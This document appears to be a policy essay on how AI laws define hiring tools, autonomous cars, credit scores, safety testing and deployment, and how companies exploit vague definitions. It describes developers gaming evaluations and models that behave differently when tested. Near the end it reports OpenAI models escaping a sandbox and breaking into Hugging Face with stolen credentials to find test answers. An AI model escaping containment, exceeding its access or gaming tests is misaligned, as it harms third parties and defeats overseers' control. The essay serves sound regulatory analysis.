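Ordinary discrimination law may reach further than these bills. Derek Mobley sued Workday in federal court, saying that employers using its software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 the judge let much of the case go ahead without requiring Mobley to show that the software controlled the decisions. The judge reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, took part in them by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

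### Cars with a person at the wheel

California has required a permit for testing autonomous vehicles on public roads since 2014. Its vehicle code defines autonomous technology as technology capable of driving a vehicle "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without a permit. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the project, said that Uber's cars could not yet drive without a person monitoring them and so were not autonomous. He compared them to Teslas with Autopilot, which needed no permit.

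The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disagreed, and its rules supported its position. A company testing under a permit had to put a trained driver in the seat to watch the road. If this monitoring had made a car non-autonomous, the permit would have covered hardly any of the cars the state had designed it for. Within a week the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona. Uber accepted a California permit in March 2017.

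A permit cost only $150, but permit holders had to report collisions and every occasion on which a driver had to take over. Uber argued openly for its reading, so this was a legal dispute rather than concealment. A year later in Tempe, Arizona, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. In 2018 California rewrote its definition of a test vehicle to expressly include cars that need constant supervision by a human test driver.

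Tesla had more success with a similar argument. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must supervise throughout. At Level 3, drivers can stop supervising until the car alerts them to take over. Tesla told the DMV that its Full Self-Driving software was a Level 2 system, so customers using it were not testing autonomous vehicles and Tesla did not have to report each time they took over from the software. The DMV accepted this, though it told a state senator in January 2022 that it was reconsidering.

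Tesla has a better case than Uber had. Its customers are legally responsible for driving, and its cars monitor their attention. But the definition refers to capability, and in January 2026 Tesla began giving some taxi rides in Austin, Texas, with no supervisor in the car. Tesla would struggle to argue that closely related software in California isn't capable of driving unmonitored, unless the Austin service depends on local maps or remote staff that customers' cars don't have.

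Regulators have mostly worked around the classification. Since 2021 the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as more automated ones. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million cars after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and broken other traffic laws.

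In December 2025 California's DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misled buyers, and threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars for 30 days. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not impose the suspension. This corrected what Tesla told its customers, but the software was still classified as driver assistance. NHTSA's crash-reporting requirement is a better model for drafters, because a company gains much less by choosing one classification over another when it must report crashes under both.

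### A credit score as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with divided responsibility in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions, such as consent, come with safeguards.

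A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

If the court had accepted this, Article 22 might have protected nobody. SCHUFA produced the score automatically but would not have counted as making a decision, and the bank's decision might not have counted as solely automated, because a member of its staff may have been involved. The bank also could not have explained the score, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it.

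In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The judges read "decision" broadly, partly because a narrow reading would have let companies get around the article by splitting the work between them. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

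This test depends on what the recipient does with a score, so neither SCHUFA's description of its role nor a bank clerk's signature settles the matter. Firms can still dispute how heavily a lender relies on the score. After the judgment, SCHUFA said that most of its customers considered its scores important but not usually decisive on their own. That doesn't put the scores outside the test, since a bank can draw strongly on a score without relying on it alone. The German court's evidence about how often a low score leads to a refusal is more useful, and a drafter could write that kind of evidence into the definition. If lenders refuse 95% of applicants whose scores fall below some point, the law could presume that they draw strongly on the score and let the credit agency prove otherwise.

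### How federal agencies classify their own AI

Public bodies also have to decide whether their software still belongs in a category when a human takes part in the decision. US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. Under an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, a use is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their effects and monitor them. Under the memorandum, an agency can classify a system as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

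The inventories for 2024 followed an earlier memorandum, which also used the words "principal basis" but called the two categories "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". Agencies listed about 2,100 uses and put about 350, or one in six, in at least one of them. The Department of Veterans Affairs put 145 of its roughly 230 uses in these categories. All the other agencies together put about 11% of their uses there.

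Much of that difference is probably innocent. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, where software that reads a scan can plainly affect someone's safety, while many other agencies use AI to search documents or draft text. But an agency can also avoid the extra work by describing a tool's output as one input among many, and the totals don't show which agencies have harmless software and which interpret "principal" narrowly.

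The form for the 2025 inventories made such judgements easier to find. The memorandum lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and for each use the form offers three answers: high-impact, not high-impact, or presumed high-impact but determined not to be. An agency that gives the last answer must explain it. New York City could similarly require employers that score applicants with software but consider themselves outside Local Law 144 to say so publicly and state how much weight they give the score. Employers that use no such software would still publish nothing, but one that had decided its managers' judgement outweighs the tool would have made a statement that an inspector could test.

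## Defining safety testing

New York City's hiring law is easy to escape, but it is fairly exact about the test it requires, a yearly bias audit. Laws on frontier models are much vaguer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their "assessments" of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't define an assessment or require a test as such. A developer might try to comply with a few days of careless testing, or with an argument that its new model resembles the last one.

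### What a testing duty has to settle

Suppose a law tells the imaginary company Alder to "test its model for safety before release". Alder's lawyers would need to know:

1. Does Alder test the finished model, an earlier version, or the whole product with its filters?
2. Which harms does it test for?
3. How hard must testers try to make the model do something dangerous?
4. Can Alder's own staff do the testing?
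5. When must they do it, and how often?
6. What result counts as failing?
7. What must Alder publish or send to the regulator?

Alder decides any point that the law leaves open.

EU law settles more of these points than any American law. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives the details. In July 2025 CSET called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

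Companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. Their methods must match the abilities of likely attackers and the way customers will use the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Independent evaluators must also test the model unless the company can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that the company could not find a qualified evaluator, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

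The US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order added that this "often" happens in a controlled environment and that dedicated teams "most often" do it, but the word "often" made neither a requirement. Two employees who spent an afternoon testing a chatbot with rude questions might have met the definition, provided they followed a plan.

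NIST, the US standards agency, published a profile of generative AI risks in 2024 that suggests ways to organise red-teaming. The profile is voluntary and sets no minimum effort or pass mark. The European standards bodies have published nothing on testing general-purpose models, so the "standardised protocols" that the AI Act refers to do not yet officially exist.

The table marks as "open" whatever a text leaves to the company.

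| Point | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | US order of 2023 | NIST profile of 2024 | European standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the test | Model, throughout its life | Frontier model; version open | As SB 53 | AI system; version open | Model or system | Open |
| Harms | Four specified risks, plus others the company judges systemic | Catastrophic risk | As SB 53 | Examples only | 12 risks | Open |
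| Effort | State of the art | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Tester | Company and outsiders, with two exemptions | Open | Open | Open | Several options | Open |
| Timing | Before and after release, at points the company sets | Before release; otherwise open | As SB 53 | Open | Before or after release | Open |
| Pass mark | Company sets it | Company sets it | Company sets it | Open | Open | Open |
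| Publication | Summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Summary of assessments and results | As SB 53 | None; results went to the government | Open | Open |

No text in the table has a pass mark that someone other than the company chose.

### How New York's testing duty shrank

New York's legislators first proposed a much stricter duty. Their original Assembly bill required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and show the auditor unredacted documents. A developer's safety protocol also had to be specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it.

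The version that the New York State Senate passed in June 2025 did not require an audit. It required developers to describe their testing procedure in detail and to record specific tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Developers had to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The text gave the state access to the protocol but did not mention access to the test records.

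The March 2026 amendment also removed the record-keeping duty. On testing, the current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from California's act mainly in requiring a framework that describes "in detail" how a developer handles matters such as risk thresholds and outside assessment. California's act does not include the phrase "in detail".

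The duty to keep records detailed enough to repeat the tests is worth reviving in another bill. It does not name any tests, so it would not go out of date, and if a developer ran a weak test, the records would show how weak it was. A drafter would only have to add that the regulator can see the records and rerun the tests.

### Passing without being safe

The easiest way to make a model look safe is to test it with little effort. Suppose Alder's model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts. If Alder allows one attempt, it reports a score of 10%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can try five times succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, and one who can try 50 times almost always succeeds. Testers can also understate a model's ability by denying it tools such as a web browser, limiting how long it reasons, or leaving in place the safety training that makes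 it refuse.

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers reported about their test settings. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible limits on the model's output in cyber tests, and results over five attempts in some tests on weapons. SB 53 would have allowed the company to publish a score from a single attempt. The act bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer that states its settings accurately has probably not misled anyone, even if the settings were weak.

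A company can also test a different version from the one it releases. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported complaints from former OpenAI staff that the company often ran safety tests on earlier versions of its models. OpenAI replied that these were "basically identical" to the final ones. They may have been, but small changes in training can matter. The same month Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public chatbot ranking, where it came second. The downloadable version later came 32nd. The ranking measured how much people liked the answers, but a safety score could shift in the same way.

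SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, and each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. A developer could therefore make ten small updates, none of them substantial, and end up with a model very different from the one it assessed.

A company can choose a safety benchmark that is easy to pass in two ways. To show that its model refuses dangerous requests, it can use crude requests that any model would refuse, such as a plain request for bomb-making instructions. To show that its model cannot do something dangerous, it can choose a test so difficult that the model fails even though it could help an attacker with most of the steps. Requiring the company to publish its scores wouldn't reveal either trick unless it also had to publish example questions, and for weapons those examples might themselves be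 dangerous.

Finally, a company can postpone its duties by calling a launch "experimental".

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental release on 25 March 2025. Paying subscribers got it first, and within days anyone could use it for free in the Gemini app. Google published no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had not published a card because the release was experimental. Doshi said that Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

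Critics pointed to two promises. Google and other companies had agreed at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on every significant new public release of a model more powerful than existing ones. They had also agreed, at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, to be open about how they managed severe risks and explain what part outsiders, such as governments, played in assessing them. Neither promise exempted experimental models, but neither defined "release" or set a deadline for the report.

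Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called it sparse and complained that it had come weeks late. The card did not mention the framework that Google had adopted for testing dangerous capabilities. A longer version at the end of April included the results of those tests and referred to outside testers without naming them. Google declared the model generally available in June.

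In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

Google had a reasonable case for previews in general, since a developer learns from early users and a model card soon becomes inaccurate if the model changes every few weeks. But people outside Google were exposed to the model from 25 March, and its risks to them did not depend on whether it was called a preview. There is no evidence that Google skipped its tests. The dispute was over how long it could withhold the results, and both sides could claim to be right because "release" was undefined.

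That April, OpenAI relied on a different term when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It said the model was not a frontier model.

### Release, deployment and internal use

SB 53 would now settle much of the Google dispute for a model above its compute threshold. The act's text in AGORA defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, modify or copy a model, or combine it with other software. A large developer must publish its summaries before or when it deploys a model, so a model card published 22 days later would breach the act.

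One exception leaves some room for experimental launches. A developer does not count as deploying a model if it gives outsiders access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. Google could hardly have claimed this exception for a free app open to everyone. A company that admitted 5,000 people from a waiting list and asked for their feedback would have a much stronger case, even though they might use the model for ordinary work.

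The EU's test is whether a provider has placed a model on the market, which happens when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges for it.

| Situation | SB 53 and RAISE Act, as amended | RAISE Act, 2025 text | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free public preview | Deployed | Deployed | On the market |
| Outside experts test the model | Not deployed | Not deployed | Probably not on the market |
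| Staff use the model for everyday work | Not deployed | Deployed | Not on the market, but duties may apply |

The most important difference between these definitions is whether they cover everyday work inside the company. New York's 2025 text counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for uses such as developing and evaluating the model, but the amendment removed this provision. The preamble to the EU's act exempts ordinary models that a company uses only for internal processes, but not models with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the relevant duties.

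A model used only inside the company that developed it can still be dangerous. It may write the company's code, have passwords to its systems and help to train the next model. SB 53 partly covers this by requiring a large developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but the act doesn't define "extensively". The quarterly summaries for the state cover "any assessment" of risks from internal use, so a developer that has done no assessment that quarter may have nothing to send.

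Outsiders can examine internal use if a company cooperates. In early 2026 the evaluation group METR studied the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Frontier Risk Report*, 2026). But American legislators continue to define deployment by whether outsiders have access to a model. The U.S. House bill, *The Frontier Act*, also refers to making a model available to a third party.

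A drafter could base the definition on exposure instead. A model would count as released once more than 1,000 people could use it, or once it could act on live systems without a person approving each step, regardless of what the company called the launch or who employed the users. The threshold would encourage companies to cap previews at 1,000 people, but a preview of that size exposes far fewer people than a public app.

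### When a company can game the required score

Even if a law names the test and the pass mark, a company may be able to pass without improving its product. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically which requirements allow this.

In their model, a regulator cannot look inside a company's AI service and sees only how it performs on a sample of cases. The company knows how often each outcome really occurs. If it pays a fee, C, to enter the market, it picks a licence from the regulator's menu. Each licence sets how much the company may earn for each possible test outcome, up to a maximum. The regulator wants companies that fail its requirement to stay away, so no licence should let them expect to earn more than C. Every company that meets the requirement should be able to find a licence that pays more than C.

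Singh and colleagues proved that such a menu exists only if the failing patterns of outcomes form a set that is closed and convex, and that it always exists if they do. Convex means that any random mixture of two failing patterns also fails. Closed is a technical condition about the boundary, which rules out a passing pattern that failing ones approach without limit. If the requirement is that a score r must exceed some threshold, whatever the threshold, convexity means that

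r(mixture of P and Q) ≤ the larger of r(P) and r(Q)

where P and Q are any two patterns of outcomes. In other words, a company can never raise its score above that of its better model by mixing in another one.

The expected earnings from a mixture of models are an average of what its parts are expected to earn, so if neither of two failing models can earn back the fee, no mixture of them can either. If the law treats such a mixture as passing, the regulator must either let failing models in or keep a passing service out.

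Worst-group accuracy violates the condition. Regulators might like this measure because it is based on the group of people a system serves worst. Suppose a law requires more than 70% accuracy for every group, and a company has two models that each fail for one of two equally large groups.

| Service | Accuracy, group 1 | Accuracy, group 2 | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 60% | 75% |
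| Model B | 60% | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Coin toss between A and B for each user | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Both models fail the test, but the company passes by tossing a coin to decide which one answers each user. It has improved neither model, and the service still gets a quarter of all answers wrong.

Singh and colleagues suggest two fixes. The regulator could treat every mixture of failing models as failing, but that would exclude an honest company whose single model is right 75% of the time for both groups. Or it could use a weighted average of the groups' accuracy, which mixing cannot raise above the better model's score. An average protects the worst-off group less than the worst-group measure does. With equal weights, a model that scores 95% for one group and 65% for the other averages 80% and beats the honest company's 75%.

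Checklists have the same problem. If a law requires passing several separate tests, a company may be able to pass them all by mixing a model that fails one with a model that fails another.

Choosing between models by coin toss may not cheat anyone, since each group does get 75% accuracy, and a regulator that cares only about group averages loses nothing. Mixing models is much more worrying for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can keep asking until the riskier model answers. For those capabilities, a law should require each model in a service to pass on its own, and inspectors would need to see how the company routes requests.

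In the paper's simulations, one regulator compared a company's outcomes with three forbidden patterns, one at a time, and licensed the company even though it had mixed the three equally. A regulator that checked against every possible mixture rejected it. But the theory assumes the evidence comes from the service customers receive, so it doesn't help against a company that tests one version and sells another.

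### Outside judgement

Test results can be unreliable because models often detect that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. Someone therefore has to judge what a good score means, and the developer has an interest in a favourable judgement.

In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its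 methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their own review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of the review. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The published review includes criticism, which is a good sign, but if Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers would not have known about it.

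The terms have since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, with no company veto over their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used much more private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought that the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removal and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material.

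SB 53 only requires a large developer to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company could use the same sentence to describe either review. The EU code similarly calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what they must be able to see or for how long. A better rule would make the company publish what the evaluators saw, how much time they had, who paid them and who could block publication.

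According to Cybersecurity Dive, the House bill would go further and require large developers to hire licensed independent verifiers, who would report to CAISI, the federal government's centre for testing AI. Licensing would make it harder for a company to choose an unqualified verifier sympathetic to it, but the company would still choose among the licensed firms.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promises outside testing "where appropriate". A company that never invited an outside tester could say that testing had never been appropriate, and nobody could prove otherwise. The declaration also sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The French AI safety group CeSIA objected that it lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

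The phrase "where appropriate" probably helped to get the signatures, and a voluntary declaration may need it. The EU code's structure is better for a law. It requires outside testing unless the company shows that one of two exemptions applies. This also allows for unusual cases, but the company has to justify the exemption to the regulator.

### A fixed list or the "state of the art"

A legislature could make the definition of safety testing much less vague by listing the tests. Every developer would give its models the same questions, tools and number of attempts. The public could then compare the results, and a company that used weaker settings would clearly be breaking the law.

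But tests quickly become outdated. Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, appeared in 2024. By February 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them, so the score could no longer distinguish a capable model from a far more capable one. Published questions also end up in training data, and developers can train for a test they know is coming. A statute that lists specific tests might therefore keep requiring them for years after they have stopped being informative.

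A rule that requires "state of the art" testing can cover new methods without being amended. The code requires signatories to use at least the state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. This exception is hard to meet because a simple test rarely rules anything out conclusively. METR (2025) wrote an example framework based on the code, with light tests at some points in a model's development and full tests at others, which suggests that a company can turn the phrase into a work plan.

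A requirement to use the best available testing methods assumes that experts agree on what good testing is. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that they do not agree on how to test for loss of control. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to know whether training merely taught it to game the benchmark. A company can therefore comply by using the best available method, even though that method may be poor. The leading developers also invent many of the methods, so they partly determine how demanding the requirement is.

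Whether a law lists specific tests or sets a general standard should depend on how mature the tests for each harm are. Hacking tests have clear right answers, so they suit a short list that all developers must use. The regulator should fix the settings, keep the questions secret and replace them once leading models approach full marks. Developers should still have to look for abilities that the list misses. For loss of control, a fixed list would give false comfort, and a law would do better to require state-of-the-art testing, records detailed enough to repeat the tests, and an outside opinion that the company cannot veto.

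## Laws that enforce a company's own definitions

Besides leaving its tests undefined, California's SB 53 requires each large developer to decide which capabilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards those capabilities require, and then to follow the rules it has written. Legislators avoid having to write the law's hardest definitions, but a company gets to write the rules that the state may later accuse it of breaking. In 2026, OpenAI and its critics argued twice about whether the company had followed its own rules, and both times they disagreed about what the company's wording meant.

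### What the act leaves to the company

The developer sets out these decisions in its frontier AI framework. Under the act's text in AGORA, the framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards they trigger, outside assessment and risks from internal use. The act doesn't set any thresholds or name any safeguards. A developer could arguably meet the duty on thresholds by writing that it asks its experts whether each model is dangerous, since that describes an approach.

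The legislature made this choice after finding that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but that some did not report enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. A summary of the bill on the tracking site LegiPlex mentions annual audits by independent third parties, but the enacted text does not require them.

A developer must review its framework every year and may change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. A developer could loosen a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that the old text would have blocked, and publish the change on 31 March. The state might argue that an unpublished text cannot be the framework, but the act doesn't specify which version governs before publication.

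SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption covers only statements, so the text provides no such defence for a developer that honestly misreads its framework and breaks it as a result, although the size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation is.

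Outsiders rarely see how a company uses its models internally, so the act protects employees who manage critical safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities.

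OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the company's first model to pass the thresholds on all three of its hacking benchmarks. The model completed 80% of the scenarios in simulated attacks on networks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model's hacking capability was High, but treated it as High because the company could not rule this out.

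The framework attaches several safeguards to that rating. The dispute was over whether one of them, protection against misalignment, applied to every model with the rating.

| Where the wording appears | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Framework, April 2025, safeguards for High cybersecurity | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment |
| Framework, April 2025, description of the risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that can bypass controls could undermine all of OpenAI's other protections |
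| System card, February 2026 | The safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |

Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards its own framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the note in the system card that explained the intended meaning. It said the safeguards were unnecessary because the model had not shown long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

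OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. The description of the risk links a model evading its controls to long-range autonomy. Another table calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any area. If a High rating for cybersecurity were enough by itself, that rule would add nothing for cybersecurity.

But it would still add something for biology, so the Midas Project's reading does not make it redundant. The list of safeguards also states no condition about autonomy. The strongest evidence is that the framework lists a model's lack of autonomy among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should have argued the point in a safeguards report instead of using it as a reason not to write one.

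The Midas Project had the better reading, but OpenAI's was not absurd. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary from ten months before the dispute, also said that the High rating triggered misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, but qualified this with "probably".

OpenAI's reading made the safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, which the company could not measure well. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes. The evidence was mixed. OpenAI thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress on hacking tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI had assumed the model was dangerous at hacking because it could not rule this out,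 but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy, even though its tests there were weaker.

OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but the monitoring ran with a delay and could not stop a harmful action in time. OpenAI said this would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

### Was an OpenAI model "Critical"?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills in an isolated environment and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models exploited an unknown flaw in the service that fetched software for them, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet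 access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke in, partly with stolen credentials.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In either case, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

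In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that a plain reading put the models at Critical. He acknowledged that "all severity levels" was vague and might require a more serious flaw than those the models had used. A single break-in could also hardly prove that a model can attack "many" critical systems. The incident fits the framework's other description of Critical much better, since the models came up with the plan to attack another company to help them pass a test. OpenAI could still have argued that Hugging Face was not a "hardened" target or that the strategy was not "novel", because the framework defines neither word.

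OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High but could not rule out Critical for Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack. It gave no separate rating for the unreleased model that had taken part.

It then paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls and let other work continue. Whether this kept the promise to halt depends on what "specified" means. Under a literal reading, a company could end the halt by writing down what safeguards it needs. But elsewhere the framework requires safeguards to be in place while a Critical model is in development, so the literal reading would defeat the framework's purpose.

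Johnston also raised the February complaint again. The models had reportedly worked alone for days, so he asked where the misalignment safeguards were. But the framework requires those safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could argue that a test is not a deployment. So even the stricter reading that the Midas Project defended in February might not have covered the test that went wrong.

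### What California did

In February the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating the Midas Project's claim. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was then building a programme to hold AI companies accountable.

The Hugging Face attack brought a stronger response. According to KQED, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack as a critical safety incident because it injured nobody and caused no catastrophic harm. Bonta still opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)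 accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. In the suit, Bonta calls the company a public nuisance, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

Public nuisance law, which long predates SB 53, covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's safety or rights, so a court can decide a claim without deciding what "Critical" means. SB 53 does not prevent such suits, because it adds to developers' duties under other laws rather than replacing them. General laws like this are a useful fallback when a company's own definitions excuse its conduct, but they apply only after something has gone wrong.

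OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted SB 53 to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are still in training or testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the safeguards might be necessary.

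The proposal would be an improvement because it would move some duties from company documents into the statute, but "monitoring" would need a definition too. The delayed monitoring that OpenAI considered inadequate for a safeguards report in February would satisfy a law that required only "monitoring". By August the company was aiming to issue alerts within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to page staff who could stop the model. A statute could set a similar time limit and list the activities monitoring must cover.

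### How the documents change

OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and substantially rewrote it in 2025. The new version removed the levels "low" and "medium", stopped tracking persuasion, and split the model autonomy category into parts. Self-improvement remained a tracked category with its own thresholds. Long-range autonomy became a "research category" without thresholds, because OpenAI considered its analysis of the danger too immature. Ten months after the rewrite, the company said a safeguard did not apply because its model lacked long-range autonomy.

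In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it as the company's own policy.

| Point | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any deployment that might plausibly reach a new threshold, including some internal agents | Models that the laws cover, if released, and "in some cases" those used internally |
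| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| High cyber capability | Lists specific safeguards, including those against misalignment | Lists no specific safeguards |
| Critical cyber capability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit halt, but no release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |

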